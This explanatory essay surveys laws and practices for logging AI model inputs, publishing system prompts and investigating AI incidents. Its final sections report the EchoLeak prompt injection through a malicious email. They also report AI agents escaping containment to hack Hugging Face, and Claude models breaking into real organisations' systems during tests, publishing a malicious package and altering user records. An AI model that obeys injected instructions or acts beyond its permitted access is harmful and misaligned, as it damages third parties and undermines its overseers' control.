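A developer's own promises could make logging compulsory. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If a company's framework promised to keep inputs for a year, deleting them after a month would break the law. Failing to follow the framework can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. However, a company can avoid this obligation by promising nothing about logs.

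New York's new AI office has the power to consider further reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). The office could try to use this power to request the relevant inputs, although a power over reporting may not extend to requiring companies to store them beforehand.

The original RAISE Act went further and would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Nobody can repeat a test of a language model without the prompts, so developers would in effect have had to keep inputs, though only for tests. The legislature repealed that version before it took effect, and the replacement has no such requirement.

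From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year and provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include any logs the developer has. The audit covers the Act's sections on frameworks and transparency but not incident reporting, and the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises without copying anything. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, so the report could be kept much longer than the logs the auditor examined.

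These rules may change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years.

### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California told reporters the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. That fits the law's definition, under which a hack that injures nobody counts only if it causes enormous damage or involves deceiving the developer. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar attack there next year would probably not be reportable either.

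In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. He then subpoenaed the company for more details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

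The state therefore got its information through an ordinary investigative power, which doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident. A subpoena can require far more detail than a three-sentence report, but only from records that still exist.

### Police reports written with AI

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, covers police reports that an officer writes wholly or partly with AI. It is much closer to an input rule. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The police agency must also keep:

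- the first draft that the AI produced
- an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report

Both must last as long as the official report does.

Suppose a witness tells an officer that the argument began "at about fifteen minutes past", but the AI's draft has "fifty" and the officer signs the report without noticing. A defence lawyer who obtains the footage and the first draft can find the error and see that it was there before the officer edited the draft.

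The lawyer still can't tell what went wrong inside the software. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, was designed to transcribe body camera audio and then have a language model write a draft from the transcript. Either step could have produced "fifty". SB 524 doesn't explicitly require keeping the transcript or the system prompt, although the transcript is the closest record of what the language model was shown.

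The law also requires the agency to identify the footage, but other rules set how long the agency must keep it. If an agency deleted the video after two years and kept the report for ten, the report would refer to a nonexistent file for eight years.

### Four years of hiring data

California's civil rights regulations have the broadest wording of any rule discussed here. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep *automated-decision system data* for four years after making the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. The term covers data used in applying such a system or resulting from it, as well as data used to develop or customise it for that employer. The general federal rule requires private employers to keep hiring records for one year.

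The wording makes a large difference in the case of the recruitment tool that misread a scanned CV. Under the EU AI Act, a log of times and scores might be enough. In California, the CV was plainly data used in applying the system, and so, almost certainly, was the text the tool extracted from it, including the wrong date. If the employer rejected the applicant on 10 January 2027, it would have to keep both until January 2031.

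It is less clear whether the employer must keep the shrunken page image that Claude read. The image is data used by the system, so the definition seems to include it. But the duty applies to records that the employer or another covered organisation "created or received". If Anthropic's servers made the image and discarded it, the employer never had it. The software company that sells the tool might count as the employer's agent and have duties of its own, but Anthropic's connection to the employer is less direct.

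The regulations give the state's Civil Rights Department records to examine if the applicant complains, and the employer must then keep relevant records until the complaint is over. They don't give applicants a general right to inspect the data.

### Prompts in financial firms

For decades, US brokers have had to keep their business communications. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep the communications they receive and send about their business, including internal memos, for at least three years, and to keep them easily accessible for the first two. A separate rule requires investment advisers to keep a narrower range of communications for five years.

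If a broker pastes a client's email into a chatbot, asks for a reply, edits the draft and sends it, the rule clearly covers the client's email and the final reply. If the client chats directly with the firm's AI assistant instead, both sides of that conversation are also communications with a customer.

The broker's prompt is harder to classify. It could count as a communication because it concerns the firm's business and the firm sent it to an outside company. But a spreadsheet formula or web search also goes to a computer, and few people would call those communications. The argument for calling the prompt a communication seems slightly stronger if it contains a client's instructions, and the argument against seems slightly stronger if it is a request to fix someone's grammar. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, told firms in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as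 they do to other technology, but that doesn't settle whether a prompt is a communication. Its later guidance lists storing prompts and outputs, and tracking the model version, as practices for firms to consider.

A firm that keeps every prompt might still keep only the typed words. The rule does not require it to save retrieved documents, system prompts or shortened histories as the model received them, unless those are business records for some other reason.

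The SEC's rules are much more precise about how to store a record than about whether a prompt counts as one. A firm can use storage that prevents any change, or a system with a complete audit trail that shows who made each change and when, and lets the firm recreate the original if someone edits or deletes it. If regulators ask for copies, the firm must provide them promptly.

### China's logs of generated content

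The logs that China's rules require may contain little of what a model read. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network operation and security events for at least six months. Rules from 2023 on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to check users' inputs and the results, and to keep the related network logs.

A further rule, which took effect in September 2025, normally requires providers to put a visible label on certain AI-generated content. A provider can give a user an unlabelled version on request after making the user's responsibilities clear, but it must keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. If a fake photograph later spreads online, the authorities can look for the person who requested the unlabelled copy. The rule is meant to trace content to people, which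 doesn't require the prompt.

The 2023 measures on generative AI also limit what providers can keep. Providers must protect users' inputs and usage records, and must not unlawfully retain inputs that could identify the user. A provider that stored every prompt in case of a dispute would need a legal justification. Regulators can require providers to cooperate with inspections and supply data, and users can ask to see, correct or delete their personal information.

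### What a crashed car records

Cars have had recorders for much longer than AI systems have. A car's *event data recorder* stores measurements from around the time of a crash. US law doesn't require ordinary cars to have one, but almost all new cars do, and federal regulations (49 CFR Part 563) specify in detail what it must store.

The recorder measures continuously and overwrites old data. A crash counts as an event if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder then saves, among other things:

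- the speed, accelerator position and brake status for the last five seconds before the crash, twice a second
- whether the driver was wearing a seat belt one second before
- the change in speed during the crash, a hundred times a second for up to a quarter of a second
- when the front airbags deployed

A car's crash recorder can store two events from one crash, such as hitting another car and then a wall. If a front airbag deploys, the recorder locks the data so that nothing can overwrite it.

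The last five seconds before a crash cover 139 metres at 100 km/h. Research found that recording only this period often missed what the driver did in the lead-up to the crash, so in December 2024 the US road safety agency issued a rule extending it to 20 seconds, or 556 metres, with ten readings a second. The first compliance date is September 2027. The number of speed readings rises from 11 to 201, which is still a tiny amount of data.

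Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others need consent or court authorisation to access them, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research. Manufacturers must make sure a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so investigators don't depend on the company's help.

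UN Regulation 157, the first UN rule for automated driving, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed on motorways. It requires a second recorder, which notes whether the driver or the system was driving rather than how the car moved. This recorder logs each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. The recorder must also identify the software version.

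The UN rule requires the manufacturer to document the storage capacity, but it doesn't specify how many seconds or events the memory must hold. Once the memory is full, the newest entry replaces the oldest. National law decides who can read the data. In Germany, traffic authorities can request it, and so can people who need it for a claim after an accident. German law requires deletion after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident.

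Neither recorder has to store images from the car's cameras. If an automated car fails to brake for a white lorry against a bright sky, the recorders can show the speed, the brake status and that the system was driving, but not whether the lorry was visible in the image the software processed.

### Would fixed fields work for text and images?

A similar recorder for the insurer's assistant might store the model's name, the image dimensions, and counts of the pages in the customer's file, the pages sent, the emails retrieved and the tokens. The record would take perhaps a hundred bytes per call and reveal almost nothing about the customer.

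It would also solve some cases. The page count would show if the software sent only three pages of a four-page file, and the dimensions would show if it shrank a page to a quarter of its size. But if the search inserted two emails from the wrong customer, the recorder would correctly show two emails, and the count wouldn't reveal the mistake. In an attack like EchoLeak, every number might look normal.

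Someone could add fields for each email's customer and for invisible characters, but probably only after learning about those failures. Crash investigators have an easier job because every car crash involves the same fairly small set of physical quantities.

A fixed duration is also a problem, because the right duration depends on what the software did to the history, which a regulator can't know in advance. For example, saving only the last input of a 50-call run would capture everything if the software resent the full history, but only a summary of the early calls if it had compacted them.

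A car's recorder saves its data when the car's speed changes suddenly. An AI system has no similar trigger, because an answer with a wrong deadline looks like any other answer.

Aircraft rules offer a better model for deciding what to record. A cockpit voice recorder keeps whatever the microphones pick up, and new large airliners in the EU must keep the last 25 hours. The rule specifies the duration and the position of the microphones, but not which words to keep. To protect the crew, US law prohibits federal accident investigators from publishing the recordings, although they can publish relevant parts of a transcript.

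An AI rule could follow the one for cockpit recorders by specifying where data is captured, how long it is retained and who can access it, and by requiring the whole request to be kept. It could also require a few fixed fields, such as the model's name and image sizes, to make records easier to search. Storage is cheap enough for this. The main objection is privacy, since a month of an insurer's prompts would expose far more people than 25 hours of cockpit recordings. The rule would therefore make most sense for decisions that can seriously harm someone.

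### The rules compared

| Rule | Record required | Retention period | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Short incident report; no input log | None for inputs; five years for information cut from published documents | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, who can share it with other public bodies |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Short incident report; no input log | As in California | The state's AI office, which can share it with other public bodies |
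| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Short incident report and annual audit report; no input log | Audit report: while a model is deployed plus five years | State emergency agency and attorney general; the public gets a redacted audit report |
| California SB 524, police reports | First AI draft, user's identity and a reference to the footage; no transcript or full prompt | As long as the official report | The police agency; others through legal process |
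| California employment regulations | Data used in an automated decision or resulting from it, which probably includes many inputs | Four years | The employer; the Civil Rights Department in a complaint |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, brokers | Business communications; unclear for internal prompts | Three years | The firm and its regulators |
| China's Cybersecurity Law and labelling rule | Network logs, and recipients of unlabelled content; no explicit duty to keep full inputs | At least six months | The provider and regulators |
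| US event data recorder rule | Fixed crash measurements; no camera images | Last five seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | The owner; others with consent, a court's authorisation or under an exception |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times and reasons for changes of control and other events; no camera images | Until newer entries replace them, subject to national law | Depends on national law |

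## Showing users what the model was shown

Most record-keeping rules serve regulators, investigators and courts. Users usually see only the chat window. Companies can choose to show them more, and the table lists five ways to do it, from least to most revealing.

| Form of disclosure | What the insurance employee could detect | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that software shortened or resized something | That page three is missing or lost a quarter of its pixels, but not which words became illegible | Very little, since the software already has the counts; some users may lose confidence in the product |
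| A preview of the processed file | A blurred footnote, a blank page, or hidden text that appears after shrinking | Roughly half a megabyte per page, plus space on the screen |
| A list of retrieved passages | An email from the wrong customer or an outdated document | Permission checks for everything on the list |
| The published system prompt | Standing instructions, such as one to keep answers short, and changes to them over time | Copying by competitors, help for attackers, and the work of keeping the page current |
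| A full export of the model input | All of the above, in the order the model received it, up to the capture point | All of the above, plus a review for other people's data |

After its image-scaling attacks, Trail of Bits recommended showing users a preview, which helps only if it shows the processed image rather than the upload. A list of retrieved documents is much less useful than the passages themselves, because a link to a 60-page claims handbook doesn't show which two paragraphs reached the model. A deployer that uses Anthropic's setting for rejecting large images can turn the error message into a notice for the user.

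### Notices of compaction

Some products tell users when software replaces earlier messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, users may see Claude "organizing its thoughts" when this happens. This summarization works on paid plans with code execution turned on. A user who knows what the phrase means can tell that the model's input has changed, but not what the summary left out.

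Some smaller products show more. Dust's *Context compaction* describes a workplace assistant with a meter for how full the context window is. At 33 percent it offers a button to compact the conversation, at 70 percent it shows a warning, and at 80 percent the user must compact before sending another message. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat service that lets users view and edit the summary that compaction produces. If the insurance employee's summary left out the deadline, the employee could put it back. The deployer would then have to log the edited summary.

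At the other extreme, OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, compacts conversations silently unless the user switches on a notice.

An app that uses Anthropic's compaction could easily show users the summary, but one that uses OpenAI's encrypted version could show only that compaction had happened.

### Memory sources and downloaded chats

ChatGPT shows users some of the personal material behind an answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a "Sources" list may appear below a response, with items such as a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email. Users can open many of these items and correct or delete some of them.

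The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations* reports that the list will show only some of the chats the model searches, though OpenAI plans to make it more complete. A user who finds an old chat on the list has good evidence that it contributed to the answer, but can't conclude much from a chat's absence.

OpenAI leaves the list out of shared links. Suppose an employee sends a colleague a link to a chat in which ChatGPT recommended a repair firm. The colleague sees the question and answer, but not the memory that the employee had used that firm before.

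Downloaded chat histories have similar gaps. They are mainly copies of the messages, so they would not normally include the system prompt, the summary that replaced old messages or the reduced copy of an image. They can also make the input look more complete than it was. Claude's app keeps the full chat history after summarising it, so a download could contain every message even if the model had only a summary of the earlier ones. A user can check whether the system prompt is missing by searching the file for a distinctive sentence from the published version.

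### Which companies publish their system prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chat apps in August 2024. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) reports that the first set covered three models and that Anthropic promised to add future changes. Readers can compare versions to see which instructions Anthropic added or removed, as Willison did in April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

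The published text covers only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish. Updates to the system prompts don't apply to the API, so the insurer's assistant doesn't receive them. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, adds that the published prompts omitted the descriptions of Claude's tools.

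xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after a scandal. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised, as it had with an earlier one in February. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

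Within two months the published prompts proved incomplete. Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, and xAI blamed several instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this text had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating the page by hand, so the people most likely to notice a bad instruction couldn't see it until someone remembered to post it. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

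xAI went further than its competitors in one respect. By November 2025, its collection included the text that xAI adds to API requests. A deployer needs this text to complete its own record.

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, calls the Model Spec the main published document on system instructions and lists other material as third-party or possibly leaked. The instructions for OpenAI's Codex coding agent are also public and include a rule against mentioning goblins unless they are relevant.

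OpenAI appears to have added text to GPT-5 API calls, and as of August 2025 it had not officially documented that text. One person extracted a version that set the default level of detail to 3 out of 10. In *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison thinks the extract is probably accurate and asks OpenAI to document everything it feeds into the model. Without that documentation, a deployer that found GPT-5's answers too short might blame its own prompt.

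The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared nine companies and found that only Anthropic shared both a system prompt and a specification of intended behaviour. OpenAI shared only a specification, xAI shared some prompts, and the other six, including Google DeepMind and Meta, shared neither.

### Matching a published prompt to a conversation

Suppose someone chatted with Claude Opus 5 on 1 October 2026 and wants to know which system prompt it received. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) has an entry dated 24 July, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a later one dated 9 November. If Anthropic made no other changes in between, the July entry is the best candidate. There are still several reasons why the model may have received something else:

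- If web search was on, Claude received an unpublished version. Even with it off, Anthropic says only that "some chats" use the published text.
- The published text has a placeholder for the current date and time, and it doesn't include the user's own memories or preferences.
- Anthropic may add reminders during the chat. The July entry names six, including one for long conversations that Anthropic attaches to the user's own message, but doesn't give their wording.
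- The user may have selected a different model. The entry explains that Anthropic redirects some requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5 for safety reasons.

A published prompt is therefore a good guide to a company's general instructions and weak evidence of what the model received in one conversation.

Users sometimes ask the model to repeat its instructions. Willison asked ChatGPT's study mode in several ways and got the same text each time. That is fairly good evidence that the text is the real prompt, because a model is unlikely to invent the same long passage repeatedly. But publishing a prompt makes this test less reliable, since a model with web search might find the published text and repeat that instead. Willison thought Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, might have done this and returned the ordinary version's prompt.

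Software that runs on the user's own computer is easier to check. Willison intercepted the system prompt that Claude Code was using in October 2025. Interception gives an exact copy of what left the computer, although Anthropic's servers could still add to the prompt before it reaches the model.

Chat companies could make matching much easier by showing a hash of the system prompt beside each answer, along with the values that filled any placeholders. A user could then hash the published text and compare the two hashes. For an unpublished version, the company could show the hash now and release the text later. The user would still have to trust the company to show the right hash, as with a provider's signed receipt.

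### How far the right of access reaches

In the EU, people can demand some of this material. Article 15 of the GDPR gives them a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

If the insurer's customer makes such a request, the right covers the letter, the customer's emails, the result from the claims database, the model's answer about the claim, and the text that the insurer's software derived from them. A job applicant whose scanned CV was misread could ask the employer for the extracted text and find "2018 to 2019" where the CV has 2013. Neither the EU AI Act's logging articles nor the draft standards give the applicant as direct a way to find the error.

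The customer might receive a list of facts rather than the documents. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, and that it can include whole documents if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively. The customer could argue that only the page images sent to Claude show whether the insurer processed the letter accurately. The insurer could reply that the original PDF contains the same personal data, and it isn't clear who would win.

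Memories are an easier case because the notes an assistant stores about a user are personal data, including notes it inferred rather than copied. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, so an access request could reveal more than the settings page does. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and the right of access would normally cover those logs while they exist.

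A general system prompt contains nothing about the customer, so the right of access doesn't cover it. If the software inserts the customer's name and claim number, the right covers those details but not the surrounding instructions.

Two further limits come from other people's rights. The insurer has to protect the neighbour mentioned in one of the emails, usually by masking the name. It can also withhold trade secrets, but under the GDPR's recitals this should not lead it to refuse all information. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

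The right covers only data that still exist, and the GDPR's recitals say that organisations should not keep data solely in case someone asks for them. It also helps little with an encrypted compaction item, which the insurer could hand over but the customer couldn't read.

### What US agencies can ask vendors to disclose

US federal purchasing rules give government buyers a way to ask for system prompts. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order lets vendors show they are open about any ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, among other documents.

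The White House budget office set out the details that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, resources for users and a way to send feedback. System prompts are instead on a second, optional list for agencies that need more information for their planned use. An agency that buys through another company can also ask about any system prompt or filter that company added.

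Under the memo, agencies should avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data. National security systems are exempt. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter 2026-05* (2026) lists the memo among the rules for the department's purchases.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has proposed a stricter contract clause that would bind every company in the supply chain, including the model's developer (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). The clause was still only a proposal in August 2026. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, dated its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026)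 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June version exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties. Vendors could try to use that exemption to withhold their prompts.

The memo doesn't require an agency that obtains a prompt to publish it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't require publication either, though companies include the system prompt in a report to the AI Office. Officials can examine these prompts for bias or risk, but users can't compare them with a particular answer.

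### The case for withholding, and some partial answers

Publishing a system prompt can create security risks. Suppose the insurer uses its system prompt to tell the model to flag any claim that combines a new policy with a missing receipt. If the insurer publishes this, a fraudster will supply a fake receipt. Attackers can also use published prompts to imitate a company's own instructions. In its July entry, Anthropic names its reminders and warns Claude that users can add text and falsely attribute it to Anthropic.

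Keeping a prompt secret offers limited protection because people can often extract it. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reports warnings that attackers could exploit published prompts, but also the view that publication doesn't significantly increase the threat. The insurer could publish its general instructions without the fraud rules, then release those rules once it has replaced them. The objection to publishing is convincing for rules still in use, and only an auditor should see those.

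Companies have a commercial reason to keep system prompts secret, because a prompt can be most of a product. OpenAI, for example, built ChatGPT's study mode with custom instructions that it wrote with teachers and other specialists. A competitor with the text could quickly copy work that may have taken months. A small company that relies on someone else's model may have little else to protect.

Delayed publication would preserve some of that lead. A company could also publish only the instructions that affect users' interests, such as one to recommend its own products. But the company would choose what to reveal and might leave out the most embarrassing instruction, so an auditor should compare the public version with the full one, much as outside evaluators already examine other confidential material at some AI companies. The objection is strong for specialised prompts, but weak as a reason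 to hide instructions that put the company's interests ahead of the user's.

A full export of the insurer's input might contain other people's data, such as a neighbour's illness, another customer's address and an employee's private remarks. None of these people agreed to let the customer read this information. Masking names may not be enough to protect them, because the customer could probably still identify the neighbour.

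Privacy is the strongest of the four objections to full exports. Delay doesn't address it, since an illness is still private a year later. An employee can usually see the retrieved emails, because well-designed software retrieves only what that employee already has permission to open. The customer doesn't have that permission, but the insurer can give the customer their own data and a count of the withheld items, and let an auditor check the rest.

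Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, an export from the insurer's claims agent, which took in 5.25 million input tokens over 50 calls, would be about 13,000 pages long. No customer would read it, and a company could use it to bury an important detail. People also learn to dismiss constant notices.

Storing each message once cuts the export to about 500 pages, and a search takes seconds. Length is a good reason to keep the full input off the screen, but it doesn't justify refusing a download. The insurer could put one line under each answer, such as "4 of 4 pages sent at full size; 2 emails and 1 claim record added", with a link to each item the employee may open. It could show more noticeable warnings only when something was lost.

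## Using input records to investigate an incident

A notice under an answer can show that something went wrong, but explaining the error usually requires records from several organisations. Suppose the letter to the insurer set a deadline of 5 December, the assistant gave it as 15 December, and the customer complained in March.

### Preserving and collecting the records

The investigator's first job is to stop routine deletion, because the insurer's six-month schedule would erase the December inputs in early June. The hold should cover the whole conversation as stored in the gateway's log, the monitoring service and the backups, along with the file that links codes to employees and old versions of the system prompt and the search index. Someone should also copy the current software, since a developer who hears about the complaint may fix the fault before anyone has recorded it. The same day,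 the investigator should ask Anthropic and any outside tool operators to preserve what they hold. By March, Anthropic's ordinary 30-day copies would probably be gone, but flagged data or uploaded files might remain.

The next step is to set the time window. It should start when the oldest relevant item entered the system, which may be long before the employee's question. An email that the search retrieved on 3 December might have arrived in October, and a stored memory could be older still. The window should end after the last action that a person or software took because of the answer. The investigator can only guess at these dates before seeing the input, so the hold on deletion should cover a longer period than the first guess.

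Then the investigator collects records from everyone who handled the input or supplied part of it.

| Who holds the records | What to ask for | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|
| User | Original file, screenshots, account settings and permissions | What the user supplied, and what the assistant had permission to open |
| Deployer | Outgoing requests, responses, search logs, prompt versions | What the software assembled, and why |
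| Provider | The request as it arrived, later additions and removals, the model version | What changed after the request left the deployer |
| Tool operator | Its own log of requests and results | Whether the tool returned what the deployer's log shows |

Users may be the only people who have some details, such as their browser settings or the software on their computer. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to provide these voluntarily. The user should also supply the conversation's ID, since developers such as OpenAI can use it to find the matching logs.

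Different organisations' clocks may disagree, and a small error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the claims database logs changes but not lookups. Its log shows that a clerk changed the deadline from 5 to 15 December at 09:15:30. The gateway's log shows that the assistant finished its answer at 09:14:16, so the database seems to have still held the correct date, 5 December, when the assistant answered. But if the database's clock was more than 74 seconds ahead of the gateway's, the clerk made the change before the assistant finished.

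To check this, the investigator needs an event that appears in both logs, such as the note the assistant saved to the claim that morning. The gateway sent the note at 09:20:00 and received confirmation at 09:20:01, but the database logged it at 09:21:35. The database's clock was therefore 94 to 95 seconds fast, and the clerk actually made the change at about 09:13:55, just before the assistant looked up the claim.

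### Rebuilding the calls and testing explanations

The investigator only needs to rebuild the first call whose output contained the error, any call that acted on the error, and any call where the correct information entered or left the input. In the insurer's case, this is the second call, which included both the letter and the lookup result.

Before anyone sees the rebuilt input, the employee and the developers should write down what they believe the model received. Otherwise they may adjust their memories to fit it. The employee might list four pages and a question, and the developers might add the system prompt and two emails. If nobody lists the database result, or everyone assumes it was correct, the investigator has a difference between their beliefs and the record that is worth testing.

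The test is to replay the call with one element changed. The insurer can't reproduce Claude's calculations exactly, but it can compare how often each version of the input leads to the error. These results are invented:

| Input | Answers of "15 December" in 20 replays |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 19 |
| Database result changed to 5 December | 0 |
| Page three of the letter removed | 20 |

The wrong date came from the database. The replays reveal a second fault, because the recorded input had both dates and the model almost always gave the wrong one. Correcting the database would fix this claim, but the same error might occur the next time a letter and the database conflict.

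### When a piece is missing

An investigator can sometimes reach a conclusion even when part of the input record is missing. If the insurer had lost the lookup result, the investigator could replay the call with each plausible value, such as 5 December, 15 December and "no claim found". If only 15 December produced the error, the database probably returned that date. If all three produced it, the missing result doesn't matter much. If two did, the report should name both possibilities and leave the cause open.

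Other gaps limit what the investigator can report. Without Anthropic's records, the insurer can confirm only what it sent. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator may be able to say what it was shown but not which part of that input caused the answer. A missing entry doesn't show that nothing happened, unless a separate, reliable log covers the same period.

### What the public accounts of EchoLeak left open

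EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data without any action by the recipient. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues applied their three groups of causes to the public information about EchoLeak and found information missing for each, which shows how much an outsider can miss.

Copilot's scaffolding failed to catch the malicious text coming in and to stop the confidential data going out. Its design is not public, so outsiders can't fully determine its limitations. They also know little about which kinds of email would trigger these failures. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for a trusted request, or it may have identified it as malicious and complied anyway.

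| Open question | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Did a filter examine the email, and in what form? | The input and output of each filter |
| Which emails could trigger the failure? | The emails as Copilot received them, including ones that had no effect |
| Did the model recognise the text as malicious? | The complete model input, the model's written reasoning and replays |
| Did Microsoft's fix remove the cause? | Change logs for Copilot's defences, and replays on the old and new versions |

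The third question matters because the two failures have different remedies. If the model couldn't distinguish the email from the user's request, Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly. If the model could distinguish them but followed the email's instructions anyway, clearer marking might not help. An investigator could replay the call, changing only the wording that marks the email as outside material. If the model then ignored the hidden text, poor marking was probably part of the cause. The model's reasoning would be useful supporting evidence, though it may not accurately reflect how the model produced its response.

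An investigator who sent the same email to Copilot today would be testing Microsoft's fix rather than the original flaw. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and software environment, and suggest supervised access for serious cases. They don't expect companies to publish all of this. A complete set of working emails would help attackers, which is a good reason to give it only to investigators.

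### What Anthropic's models were told

Anthropic's test incidents are much better documented. Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and it published them on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, which ran the tests with Anthropic, was conducting its own investigation.

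Each test was a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the prompts set no limits on where they could search. But a configuration mistake had left internet access on, and neither company knew.

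In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models all had the same false information about the internet, but they received different inputs afterwards.

| Model | Evidence it received that the systems were real | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Real internet domains, and protection against bots on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed |
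| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates, mixed with apparent signs of a simulation, and later a real company's name | It broke into a third party's system, then stopped when it recognised the company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The live website of a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | It acknowledged that the site was real but treated it as part of the exercise, and downloaded and altered user records |
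| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that its own reasoning briefly suggested might be unrelated to the exercise | It broke into a third party's machine after failing to end the task |

In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An explanation that depends on a false statement about internet access therefore can't simply be applied to this incident.

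### How Anthropic's judgement changed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the prompts had led the models to believe, arguably with good reason, that real systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

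The prompts were the same in both analyses, but the September analysis focused much more on what the models received after the prompt. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, or in about 1 percent of its actions.

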